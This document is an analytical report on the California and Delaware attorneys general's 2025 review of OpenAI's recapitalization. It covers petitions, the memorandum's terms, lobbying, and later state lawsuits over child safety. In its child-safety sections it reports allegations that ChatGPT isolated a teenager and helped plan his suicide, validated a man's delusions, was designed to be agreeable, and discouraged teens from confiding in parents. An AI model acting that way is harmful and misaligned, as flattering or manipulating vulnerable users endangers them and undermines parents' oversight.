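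A week after the reversal of 5 May, Hedley and four others wrote again. Not For Private Gain (2025) said that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but objected that if the nonprofit fired the PBC's directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit and the mission, and might have to make the same choice. The campaign wanted the PBC's certificate to state that the mission comes first, and wanted the nonprofit, or an equally strong independent body, to have the power to enforce this.

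The most basic of those powers was the right to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives. The letter cited press reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether to grant this right. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit could remove directors at any time and for any reason under the new plan. OpenAI may have decided this before the letter arrived, so the timing does not show that the campaign caused the decision.

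Some former employees made a similar case in court rather than to the attorneys general. On 11 April 2025 they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, but the judge later rejected the brief. In it, they described nonprofit control as a fundamental safeguard that also helped OpenAI attract talent. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted this passage to Bonta to defend the 2019 structure, although OpenAI had complained that the structure made hiring harder and its first plan would have dismantled it.

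Separately from both groups, Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Markup, Meta urged him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company and warned that startups could otherwise enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Meta competes with OpenAI and would have gained if OpenAI had trouble raising funds. But the California petitioners, who were not competitors, also warned that other startups might copy OpenAI.

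### OpenAI's answer to the April petition

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the coalition on 15 May 2025, ten days after OpenAI withdrew the plan the petitioners wanted to stop. They told Bonta that they would not address every legal argument. The table compares the petition's main points with OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

| Petitioners' claim | OpenAI's reply | Did OpenAI answer it? |
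|---|---|---|
| The 2019 transfer and later deals favored investors over the charity | The nonprofit received fair value in 2019 and still holds its stake; the Microsoft deals were at arm's length | In part. The lawyers gave no figures and did not discuss how later deals reduced the nonprofit's share |
| OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer under section 5913 | OpenAI announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office | In part. The lawyers cited a filing of November 2020, but the section requires notice before a transfer |
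| Financial interests overrode the board in November 2023 | Nothing shows that employees acted for money; OpenAI has since added independent directors and stricter conflict rules | In part. The lawyers did not discuss why the board dismissed Altman |
| Dropping the open-source promise diverted charitable assets | None | No |
| The restructuring would end nonprofit control | The nonprofit will keep control | Yes, but only because OpenAI had changed the plan after the petition |
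| Private profits violate the federal tax exemption | The business serves the mission, and the Internal Revenue Service decides such questions | Yes |
| Bonta has authority over the assets, and California law applies to them | The lawyers declined to argue the point while talks continued | No |
| Independent charities should receive the assets | The claims are unfounded, so the remedy is unjustified | Yes, though without a response to the request for a full accounting |

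OpenAI's best answer was on tax, because Bonta's office had written in April, when it refused Musk's application, that the Internal Revenue Service decides these matters. The lawyers also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the view that a charity may pursue its mission through a business. It is less useful on private profit, because the lawyers described Google and Yahoo as Mozilla's commercial partners, while OpenAI's investors had claims on its profits.

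Oddly, the lawyers ignored the open-source promise, even though they had a reasonable defense. The 2015 certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable", and the petitioners themselves acknowledged concerns about open-source AI. But a full answer would have required the lawyers to say whether assets acquired under the old wording were still bound by it. Elsewhere in the letter, they avoided that kind of question by assuming, only for the sake of argument, that a charitable trust existed.

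The reply also gave little evidence of the board's independence, though doubts about it were the coalition's reason for wanting to move the assets. The lawyers listed the directors' careers and described most of them as independent. But the petitioners had complained about what happened to an earlier board when it opposed the chief executive, and impressive careers do not show that the new directors would fare better.

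### Why OpenAI changed its plan

On 5 May 2025, Taylor explained why OpenAI had withdrawn the first plan. The announcement, as quoted by Lawfare, attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. O'Leary and Savitt gave Bonta the same explanation ten days later. In October, the Delaware Department of Justice claimed a more active role for the two offices, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

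Everyone involved had a reason to credit the attorneys general. Jennings was announcing the result of her own review, and OpenAI was flattering two officials who could still sue it. The change itself is better evidence that the offices mattered. OpenAI dropped its proposal to end nonprofit control, which was the part of its plan most vulnerable under the Kirby case, and kept the ordinary stock that investors wanted. A company trying to avoid a lawsuit by an attorney general would probably have made the same choice.

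It is less clear whom OpenAI meant by "civic leaders". On 15 April it had named a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. The members included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that the appointments came just when OpenAI needed support for its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The commission had ties to the petitioners through Robert Ross, a member whose successor as head of the California Endowment signed the April petition.

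OpenAI may have meant the petitioners, but it did not give them what they had asked for. After the reversal, Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation again called on OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent public trust, in a statement reprinted in the foundation's *News Round-Up*. The new plan came much closer to Not For Private Gain's main request, and OpenAI announced it 18 days after the date on that campaign's first letter.

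Musk may also have influenced the decision, though probably more through his takeover bid than his lawsuit. The judge had already refused his request to halt the restructuring, Law360 reported. His group's $97 billion offer was a more immediate problem, because the coalition treated it as a minimum value for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI (2025) dismissed it as a "fake takeover bid" in counterclaims filed on 9 April, the day of the petition. Leaving control with the nonprofit was a simpler solution, since a charity that is not selling control does not have to price it. OpenAI's lawyers made this argument to Bonta in May, saying the bid would be irrelevant even if it had been genuine.

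OpenAI was considering a form of nonprofit control before the April petitions. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI might give the nonprofit special voting rights in the new company to fend off Musk. The petitioners therefore probably did not give OpenAI the idea. The attorneys general, who had both been asking questions since the previous year, may still have influenced OpenAI.

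Investors' demands explain why OpenAI hurried better than why it reversed course. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* presented the whole conversion as an attempt to secure SoftBank's money. The end-of-2025 deadline came well before the October 2026 one, so it made the threat of a long lawsuit more serious.

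The wording of the investors' conditions may have made that compromise possible. In a court filing quoted by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said investors in its latest rounds could withhold or reclaim money if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". OpenAI could meet that condition by issuing ordinary stock, even if the nonprofit stayed in control, as the campaign had suggested in April.

OpenAI most likely changed this part of its plan because of pressure from the attorneys general, since it had little time for a trial against either of them. Musk's bid gave it another reason to leave the nonprofit in control. But Jennings did not say in her announcement whether she had threatened to sue, and OpenAI's lawyers described their dealings with the two offices only as cooperative. Letters between the offices and OpenAI from early 2025, or minutes of the nonprofit's board, could show whether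 the directors expected a lawsuit or had already decided to keep control for their own reasons.

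## The child-safety letter of September 2025

After OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, Bonta and Jennings spent the summer examining the revised plan. Meanwhile, reporters, families and other attorneys general linked AI chatbots to harm to children and to several deaths. By September, the two offices were asking OpenAI's board about ChatGPT's safety as well as the company's structure.

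### How the deaths entered the review

The first warning came on 25 August 2025, when 44 attorneys general, including Bonta and Jennings, wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other AI companies. The letter was mainly about Meta. Reuters had published leaked rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The attorneys general admitted that regulators had been too slow to deal with social media and warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it", according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter for them, noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

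That same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death, the trade publication Insurance Journal reported. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his delusions about her.

In the first week of September, Bonta and Jennings met senior members of OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware. They then sent OpenAI's board a joint letter on 5 September, in which they called the deaths "unacceptable" and wrote, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work."

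### The legal argument in the letter

Bonta and Jennings based their letter on OpenAI's status as a charity. They wrote that the recapitalization plan "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Those beneficiaries are all of humanity, and Bonta said in a statement quoted by Townhall that "Humanity includes children". He and Jennings concluded that OpenAI had to avoid harm before it could claim to benefit humanity. They called safe deployment "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and said their offices would enforce it, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

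They also asked for more information about OpenAI's safety precautions. Many other attorneys general shared their concern, but only these two were deciding whether to challenge the recapitalization, so OpenAI had a strong reason to answer them fully. Bonta expected a response within days or weeks. He did not specify what changes OpenAI should make to ChatGPT. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*). Taylor replied that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns.

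In the same interview, Bonta said he could use antitrust, consumer protection and criminal law if OpenAI continued to put children at risk. None of these depends on OpenAI being a charity.

### When harm to users breaches a charitable purpose

The allegations about ChatGPT fit consumer protection law more easily than charity law. Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about their products, and it applies to Meta as much as to OpenAI. A state would have to show what OpenAI told parents and teenagers about ChatGPT's safety and why that was misleading, but it would not have to prove anything about the nonprofit's directors.

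Under charity law, the directors' conduct is central. A charity hospital that carelessly injures a patient may owe the patient damages, but its directors have not necessarily abandoned its purpose. Deciding how ChatGPT should respond to a distressed teenager would usually count as an ordinary judgment of the kind courts leave alone under the Kirby decision, and OpenAI's staff would probably make it without consulting the board. An attorney general would have a much better case if the directors had known that ChatGPT was harming minors and left it unchanged to protect revenue, because that would put private gain ahead of the public benefit to which the nonprofit's property is dedicated.

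The idea that OpenAI must avoid harm before it can do good also goes too far if taken literally, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and no product used on that scale will be harmless. Bonta seemed to recognize this. In early September he said that "One child harmed is one too many", but later that month he told Bloomberg that perfection was "impossible", while insisting that Raine's death had been avoidable. A more workable rule would require OpenAI to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, but the law already expects roughly that of ordinary companies, so charity law would add little.

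The two offices had a better reason to raise the deaths because they were deciding whether nonprofit control would protect the mission after the recapitalization. The nonprofit already controlled the business when Raine died, so his death gave them reason to ask, without having to prove any breach, how much that control contributed to safety in practice.

OpenAI could fairly have objected that two officials with no general power to regulate chatbots were using a decision about its ownership to obtain changes to its product. Bonta himself pointed out that the pending review gave OpenAI a reason to act besides concern for its users. But safety was part of the review before anyone sued over Raine's death. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had wanted from the start to stop the PBC's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. The deaths gave her and Bonta specific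 cases to raise with OpenAI.

### What OpenAI did about minors

OpenAI took these steps over the following year:

- **2 September 2025:** OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT, along with other safety updates.
- **September 2025:** Altman and Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, meet Bonta. By 23 September, OpenAI is also working on software to predict a user's age.
- **14 October 2025:** Altman announces on X that ChatGPT will allow erotica for verified adults from December.
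- **December 2025:** OpenAI overhauls its safety rules for minors, as reported in Benzinga's *OpenAI Adds New Guardrails To Shield Teens On ChatGPT* (2025).
- **By June 2026:** OpenAI has an age-prediction tool and gives users the more protective version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age, according to a company statement in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).
- **August 2026:** OpenAI introduces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

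OpenAI announced the parental controls three days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused them. The Raines' lawsuit and the publicity around it are a likelier explanation, although the pending review may have made OpenAI act faster. The measures of December 2025 and August 2026 came after the attorneys general had decided not to object, when OpenAI also faced pressure from other states. The review's clearest effect was to give Bonta's office access to senior people at OpenAI. Bonta said the company had put "some of their top people in a room" with his office, and he came away believing that Altman was "authentically committed" to fixing the problems.

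OpenAI did less on age checks than Bonta wanted. He thought the company should verify users' ages, but age prediction only estimates them and will sometimes be wrong. Defaulting to the protective version when a user's age is uncertain reduces the danger, but it does not help when the software classifies a child as an adult with high confidence. Altman's announcement about erotica made accurate age checks more important, since they would determine who could see it. He made the announcement one day after OpenAI had finished giving California notice of the recapitalization, and two weeks before Bonta's office signed the memorandum.

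### Paragraph 12 of the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's memorandum mentions teenagers in one sentence, in paragraph 12, where the nonprofit agreed that "OpenAI will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. Jennings's published list of commitments contains no equivalent commitment.

The sentence has some legal value. The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries, so the promise covers the business that runs ChatGPT. The word "others" extends it to vulnerable adults such as the man in Connecticut. The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI cannot withdraw from it without the attorney general's consent. The parties agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes.

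A judge could therefore hear a claim under paragraph 12, but would have little to judge it by except in an extreme case, because the memorandum sets no minimum level of protection, no deadline and no test of whether a measure works. If OpenAI removed every protection for teenagers, it would plainly have stopped undertaking measures. If it instead replaced alerts to parents with a warning screen, it would still be undertaking measures, even if the screen did much less to protect children. California courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, which might rule out a token measure, but a judge would be reluctant to use that duty to add a safety standard that the parties had left out.

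Bonta also could not easily fill the gap with what OpenAI told him in September, because under paragraph 25 the memorandum contains all the agreed terms and no other understanding binds either side. The parental controls and age prediction that OpenAI had described were therefore not contractual promises. If OpenAI had misdescribed them during the review, Bonta would have a stronger argument under paragraph 22, which makes his promise not to object conditional on his having received all the material facts.

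Paragraph 12 of the memorandum specifies neither a method nor an outcome, although Bonta had told The San Francisco Standard that he cared about "the outcome". OpenAI had a reasonable case for general wording, because chatbots change quickly and a list of features written in 2025 might soon have been obsolete. But the memorandum could still have required a result, such as independent tests showing that ChatGPT does not encourage self-harm, and left the method to OpenAI.

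Bonta supported much more precise rules in a California bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited making a companion chatbot available to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging the child to self-harm. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, two weeks before Bonta's office signed the memorandum.

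OpenAI later joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing a youth-safety measure with detailed rules. The measure would require AI companies to check users' ages, alert parents when children show signs of self-harm, and have independent auditors report child-safety risks to California's attorney general. These duties would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which may explain why OpenAI supported them but did not accept similar ones in a private agreement.

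Paragraph 12 left Bonta free to sue OpenAI under consumer law. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release may also protect minors if the committee treats harm to them as a safety issue.

### State action under other laws

After the non-objection, Jennings joined a further letter from 42 attorneys general, which Bonta did not sign. They asked OpenAI and 12 other companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Their requests were far more specific than paragraph 12, but the companies had not agreed to any of them.

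Kentucky then sued Character Technologies in early 2026, the first suit by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that OpenAI and Altman had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. He asked for damages and an end to the practices. Florida prosecutors were also conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI has denied any connection between its products and the shooting.

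Bonta and Jennings treated OpenAI's mission as a legal duty of the charity, but Uthmeier treated it as part of the company's advertising. According to PPC Land, his complaint quotes OpenAI's website, which describes safety as "core to our mission", and treats such assurances as false claims to consumers. This approach avoids the question of what the nonprofit's directors knew. OpenAI could answer that a mission statement is an aspiration, not a factual claim about how ChatGPT performs. Its advertisements are more exposed to a claim of deception, because in them the company told parents that "always-on" protections for teenagers were built into the product.

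Later that June, news broke that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that New York's attorney general had served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Such an investigation can produce the internal evidence that Bonta and Jennings had sought through the review, and it does not depend on a pending corporate transaction.

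Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own state courts in October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance (a legal wrong that harms the community at large). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, which leads it to reinforce delusions and encourage dangerous behavior. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they shared with it, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

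These laws let the states sue OpenAI's business directly, whereas charity law reaches it mainly through the nonprofit. West Virginia named eight OpenAI entities. The states want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. The states may find it hard to persuade a judge that a consumer case about a chatbot justifies that ban.

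OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the allegations may concern events before the version for teenagers appeared in August 2026, but the states argue that the new safeguards do not prove the product is safe now. In mid-November, the Associated Press still counted at least eight states suing over chatbot harm. Including Florida, which sued earlier, at least nine states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. California is not among them, because Bonta's suit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face attack.

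## Political and economic pressure on the two offices

Bonta and Jennings are both elected Democrats, and each had reasons besides charity law to care about OpenAI's future. The company employed thousands of people in California, and Delaware's leading politicians wanted it to stay incorporated there. OpenAI hired lobbyists with ties to the Democratic Party, while its critics and two of its competitors pressed the attorneys general to oppose its plan. Much of this pressure is publicly documented, but there is far less evidence that it changed either official's decision.

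### Investors' deadlines

The terms of OpenAI's $6.6 billion round gave it until October 2026 to restructure, but it had to do so by the end of 2025 to collect all of the money in the SoftBank round. Politico reported in August that $20 billion of the SoftBank money was at risk, according to a summary titled *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in September that $19 billion depended on the new structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

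The deadlines gave the attorneys general leverage but also exposed them to blame. If either office had taken another six months, OpenAI could have lost billions of dollars without any court finding that it had done anything wrong. OpenAI had agreed to the deadlines itself, so neither office owed it a quick answer. But the attorneys general supervise charities and could properly consider the potential loss, because the nonprofit's main asset was its interest in the business, and a failed funding round would have reduced the value of that interest.

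### Reports that OpenAI might leave California

In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former crisis manager in the Clinton White House, hinted to Politico that the company might not stay in California. He said people should be thinking about that question and that he hoped they would "make the right decision". In a letter the same month, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) told Governor Newsom that the AI industry was adding billions of dollars to the state's budget. The letter concerned AI safety rules, but its economic argument applied equally to the recapitalization.

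On 8 September, three days after the child-safety letter, the Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. The article relied on unnamed sources and described a move as a last resort. Bisnow reported that a spokesperson had told the San Francisco Chronicle that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", and noted that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices. The denial does not contradict the Journal's report, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

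Leaving California would have done little to protect OpenAI from Bonta, who could still have sued over anything the nonprofit had done before it left. Trying to move charitable assets out of the state during an investigation might even have given him grounds to seek an injunction. Jennings's authority would not have changed. The possibility of a move mattered because voters might have blamed Bonta for the lost jobs.

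Altman later disavowed the threat. About two weeks before the non-objection, he told Bonta that he wanted to keep OpenAI in California and would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a second Journal report. If Altman meant it, Bonta could have gone to court without putting the jobs at risk. Altman would also have already offered, without conditions, what OpenAI soon afterwards promised in exchange for the non-objection.

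San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Bonta in the same weeks to stress that OpenAI was based in the city. Altman had served on Lurie's transition team (Loizos, 2025, *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure*). Lurie's call is a documented attempt to influence Bonta, but the Journal reported that Bonta was ready to sue and held back only after OpenAI agreed to terms that included three weeks' notice of major changes and guarantees of the nonprofit board's independence.

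### The headquarters promise

The economic argument appears in the agreement itself. The memorandum from the California Attorney General's Office (2025) opens with nine recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which the parties set out the agreement's background. Six describe OpenAI's value to California. In them, the parties credit the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to the state, and predict more hiring, offices and tax revenue. None of the nine mentions safety, which comes up only in the numbered terms.

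These predictions would be hard to enforce because they come before the words "It is therefore agreed" and include no number of jobs, amount of tax or date. Paragraph 1 contains the actual promise, that the nonprofit will keep its headquarters in California and the PBC will have its headquarters there. It also links the promise to Bonta's decision by describing OpenAI as able to expand in the state "as a result of this agreement".

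The promise is subject to the mission and to the directors' duties. Paragraph 19(d) requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum does not define a headquarters, so OpenAI could keep its executives in San Francisco and hire most of its new staff elsewhere.

It is not obvious how any of this relates to a charitable purpose. OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, and a job in San Francisco does no more for that mission than a job in Texas. Directors would be neglecting their duty if they kept the company in an unsuitable place to please a state government, which explains why the mission takes priority over paragraph 1.

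The better justification for the headquarters promise is that it keeps directors, staff and records near the office that supervises the charity. That would also justify the notice requirement, since 21 days would give Bonta time to go to court before a move. But the nonprofit accepted California's jurisdiction elsewhere in the memorandum, so the promise adds only a little to the state's ability to supervise it. The need for supervision also doesn't explain the recitals about jobs and taxes.

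Bonta's office counted OpenAI's promise to remain in California as an achievement. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), the office's announcement listed it alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, the promise was also formally one of the representations Bonta relied on when he agreed not to object. The memorandum treats all the representations alike, so it does not show how much weight he gave this one.

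### Lobbying and political money

In 2024 OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold and hired its first lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento, according to the California news site CalMatters. By August 2025 it had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

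Some of OpenAI's advisers had close links to the officials it needed to persuade. Ann O'Leary, who wrote to Bonta as OpenAI's lawyer, had been Newsom's first chief of staff. The consultants Brian Brokaw and Dan Newman had worked for Newsom and kept ties with Bonta. Laphonza Butler, a former US senator and labor leader, advised the company, and Debbie Mesloh, a longtime friend of Kamala Harris, worked to soften opposition among civic groups. Orson Aguilar, who leads the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and opposed the restructuring, told Politico that OpenAI would "spend what it takes to get their way".

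Senior OpenAI executives also met Bonta's office, though the company told Politico that the meeting did not concern the restructuring. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) noted that his decision followed "a heavy lobbying campaign". The timing alone does not show that the lobbying worked, because a company under investigation has to talk to the investigators whether or not it has a good case. Evidence that it worked would have to show that Bonta dropped a demand after a particular lobbying contact, and no published document shows this.

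The known political donations are even harder to connect with the review. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation, according to federal records compiled by Mission Local. Altman gave much smaller sums, including $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reported that by mid-2026 Leading the Future had spent more than $15 million on Democratic primaries and other House races, and more than $8 million on Republican congressional races. OpenAI said it did not direct the committee, but the Revolving Door Project disputed this.

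This money went to federal politics, but an elected attorney general might reasonably worry about provoking donors on that scale. Federal records do not cover campaigns for state office, so they cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI gave money to Bonta or Jennings.

### The rise and fall of AB 501

For ten days in the spring of 2025, a California bill threatened to take the decision on OpenAI's restructuring away from Bonta. Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the state assembly, filed AB 501 on 24 March. It did not name OpenAI but covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five years. The bill would have barred such a nonprofit from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or converting itself into a business corporation, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025).

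Supporters collected signatures for an open letter and argued in *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion* that OpenAI was legally bound to build safe AGI for everyone's benefit and should have to keep that commitment. The letter's signatories included Lawrence Lessig, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which had its own reasons to oppose the restructuring.

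On 3 April Papan replaced the bill's entire text with provisions about liens on aircraft. She did not announce the change, and the activist group Stop AI was among the first to notice it, a few days later. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus repeated a rumor that Altman had called Papan just before the change, but he offered no evidence and urged journalists to investigate. The bill kept its number, AB 501, and became law on 27 September 2026 as a measure on lawsuits and liens, according to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026).

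The sudden rewrite raises the suspicion that OpenAI intervened, but Papan may have had other reasons. The bill was legally vulnerable because OpenAI could have argued that Delaware law governs whether a Delaware corporation may convert. It might also have come too late, since a California law passed in 2025 would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

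The bill's disappearance made Bonta's decision more important. A statute would have applied to OpenAI regardless of what its lobbyists told him. Without one, OpenAI's lobbyists and Californians who wanted to stop the restructuring both had to persuade him to use his discretion in their favor.

### Subpoenas to critical nonprofits

OpenAI also put pressure on the organizations that were urging the attorneys general to act. By mid-October 2025 the company had issued subpoenas in the Musk lawsuit to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the April petition, and the AI policy groups Encode and the Midas Project.

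OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded or directed its critics. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. This was a legitimate subject because Musk was a competitor and OpenAI had brought counterclaims against him.

Many of the subpoenas, however, went well beyond Musk, seeking the names of everyone who had ever funded the organization and all its documents about the restructuring, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for all its communications with journalists and others. A narrower request for Musk's payments and instructions would have been enough to answer OpenAI's stated question, with far less burden on small organizations.

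The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. Even if they were right, the subpoenas would have affected the two offices only indirectly, by discouraging people from sending them evidence or arguments. The main petitions had reached the offices by the spring of 2025, and the coalition behind the April petition was still writing to Bonta in May 2026. Other groups may have kept quiet, but there is no public record of any that did.

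### Delaware's interest in keeping OpenAI

Delaware's economic interest was in keeping OpenAI incorporated there, since the company's offices and most of its staff were elsewhere. Companies incorporate in Delaware partly for its specialized courts and predictable law, and they pay the state an annual franchise tax. Delaware capped that tax at $250,000 even for the largest corporations, so the direct revenue from any one company is small. Losing a company as prominent as OpenAI would mainly have hurt the state's reputation with other businesses.

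On 28 October 2025, Delaware politicians openly welcomed OpenAI's continued presence in the state. Governor Matt Meyer said he was "proud that OpenAI will continue to call Delaware home" and praised the public benefit corporation as "a cutting-edge Delaware entity" (Delaware Governor's Office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). Senator Chris Coons said the agreement strengthened Delaware's standing in corporate governance and that he looked forward to OpenAI staying "for many years" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

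Both men spoke after Jennings had decided, and neither described any attempt to influence her. Her published list of commitments includes nothing comparable to the promise California obtained about OpenAI's headquarters. Delaware's reputation also gave her a reason to be strict, because donors and investors who rely on its courts need to know that the state enforces a charity's founding documents.

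### Pressure from competitors and the offices' independence

Musk and Meta, both competitors of OpenAI, wanted the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. In a December 2024 letter, Meta told Bonta that the conversion would "flout the law", according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. Politico found that OpenAI's advisers responded to new criticism by looking for links to Musk, who was unpopular with many California Democrats.

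Bonta's handling of Musk is the clearest evidence that a competitor did not control the review. His office refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue in the state's name, but continued its own investigation for six more months. Musk's lawyer later criticized the result as a "hastily arranged deal", Bloomberg Law reported. That complaint is unfair to the review as a whole, since Bonta's office had been asking questions since 2024. It fits the final stage better, because only about two weeks passed between OpenAI's formal notice and the signing of the memorandum.

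Both offices described their work as protecting charitable assets. Bonta's office told CalMatters in January 2025 that it was committed to preserving such assets "for their intended purpose", but to protect the investigation's integrity, it declined to discuss it. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, Bonta said he was relying "solely" on OpenAI's information and representations. Jennings hired her own financial adviser, which made her less dependent on OpenAI's figures. These statements and precautions are consistent with independence, but neither office has published the internal advice that would show how its lawyers weighed the economic arguments.

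Bonta's later conduct is some evidence that those arguments did not constrain him. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, California companies had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI was therefore even more valuable to California than it had been a year earlier, but Bonta still sued it. By then, though, the Hugging Face attack and warnings from AI researchers had probably made a lawsuit easier to defend to voters than it would have been in October 2025.

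## Private negotiation and the demand for a public process

Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI in private and said very little in public. Anyone could send them arguments, and many people did, but outsiders could not read the final terms until the day the recapitalization closed. Fortune reported that the former employees who wrote to both offices in April 2025 urged them to demand transparency from OpenAI.

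### What the public could see, and when

By January 2025 both investigations were public, but Bonta's office would not say whether OpenAI had answered its December questions, according to The Markup. In its May 2025 letter, which became public, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it had already "discussed in detail with your office" why it was complying with the law. Those discussions remained private.

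OpenAI gave California notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the memorandum is dated 27 October. MLex logged Bonta's statement, with the memorandum attached, at 17:43 GMT (10:43 a.m. in California) on 28 October. OpenAI closed the deal the same day, so the public had no real chance to comment on the terms before they took effect.

The recapitalization closed 18 days after the first notice, two days short of the 20 days that section 5913 requires unless the attorney general waives the period. The memorandum does not mention that section, and OpenAI may have thought it did not apply. Two more days would not have helped outsiders unless someone had published the notices.

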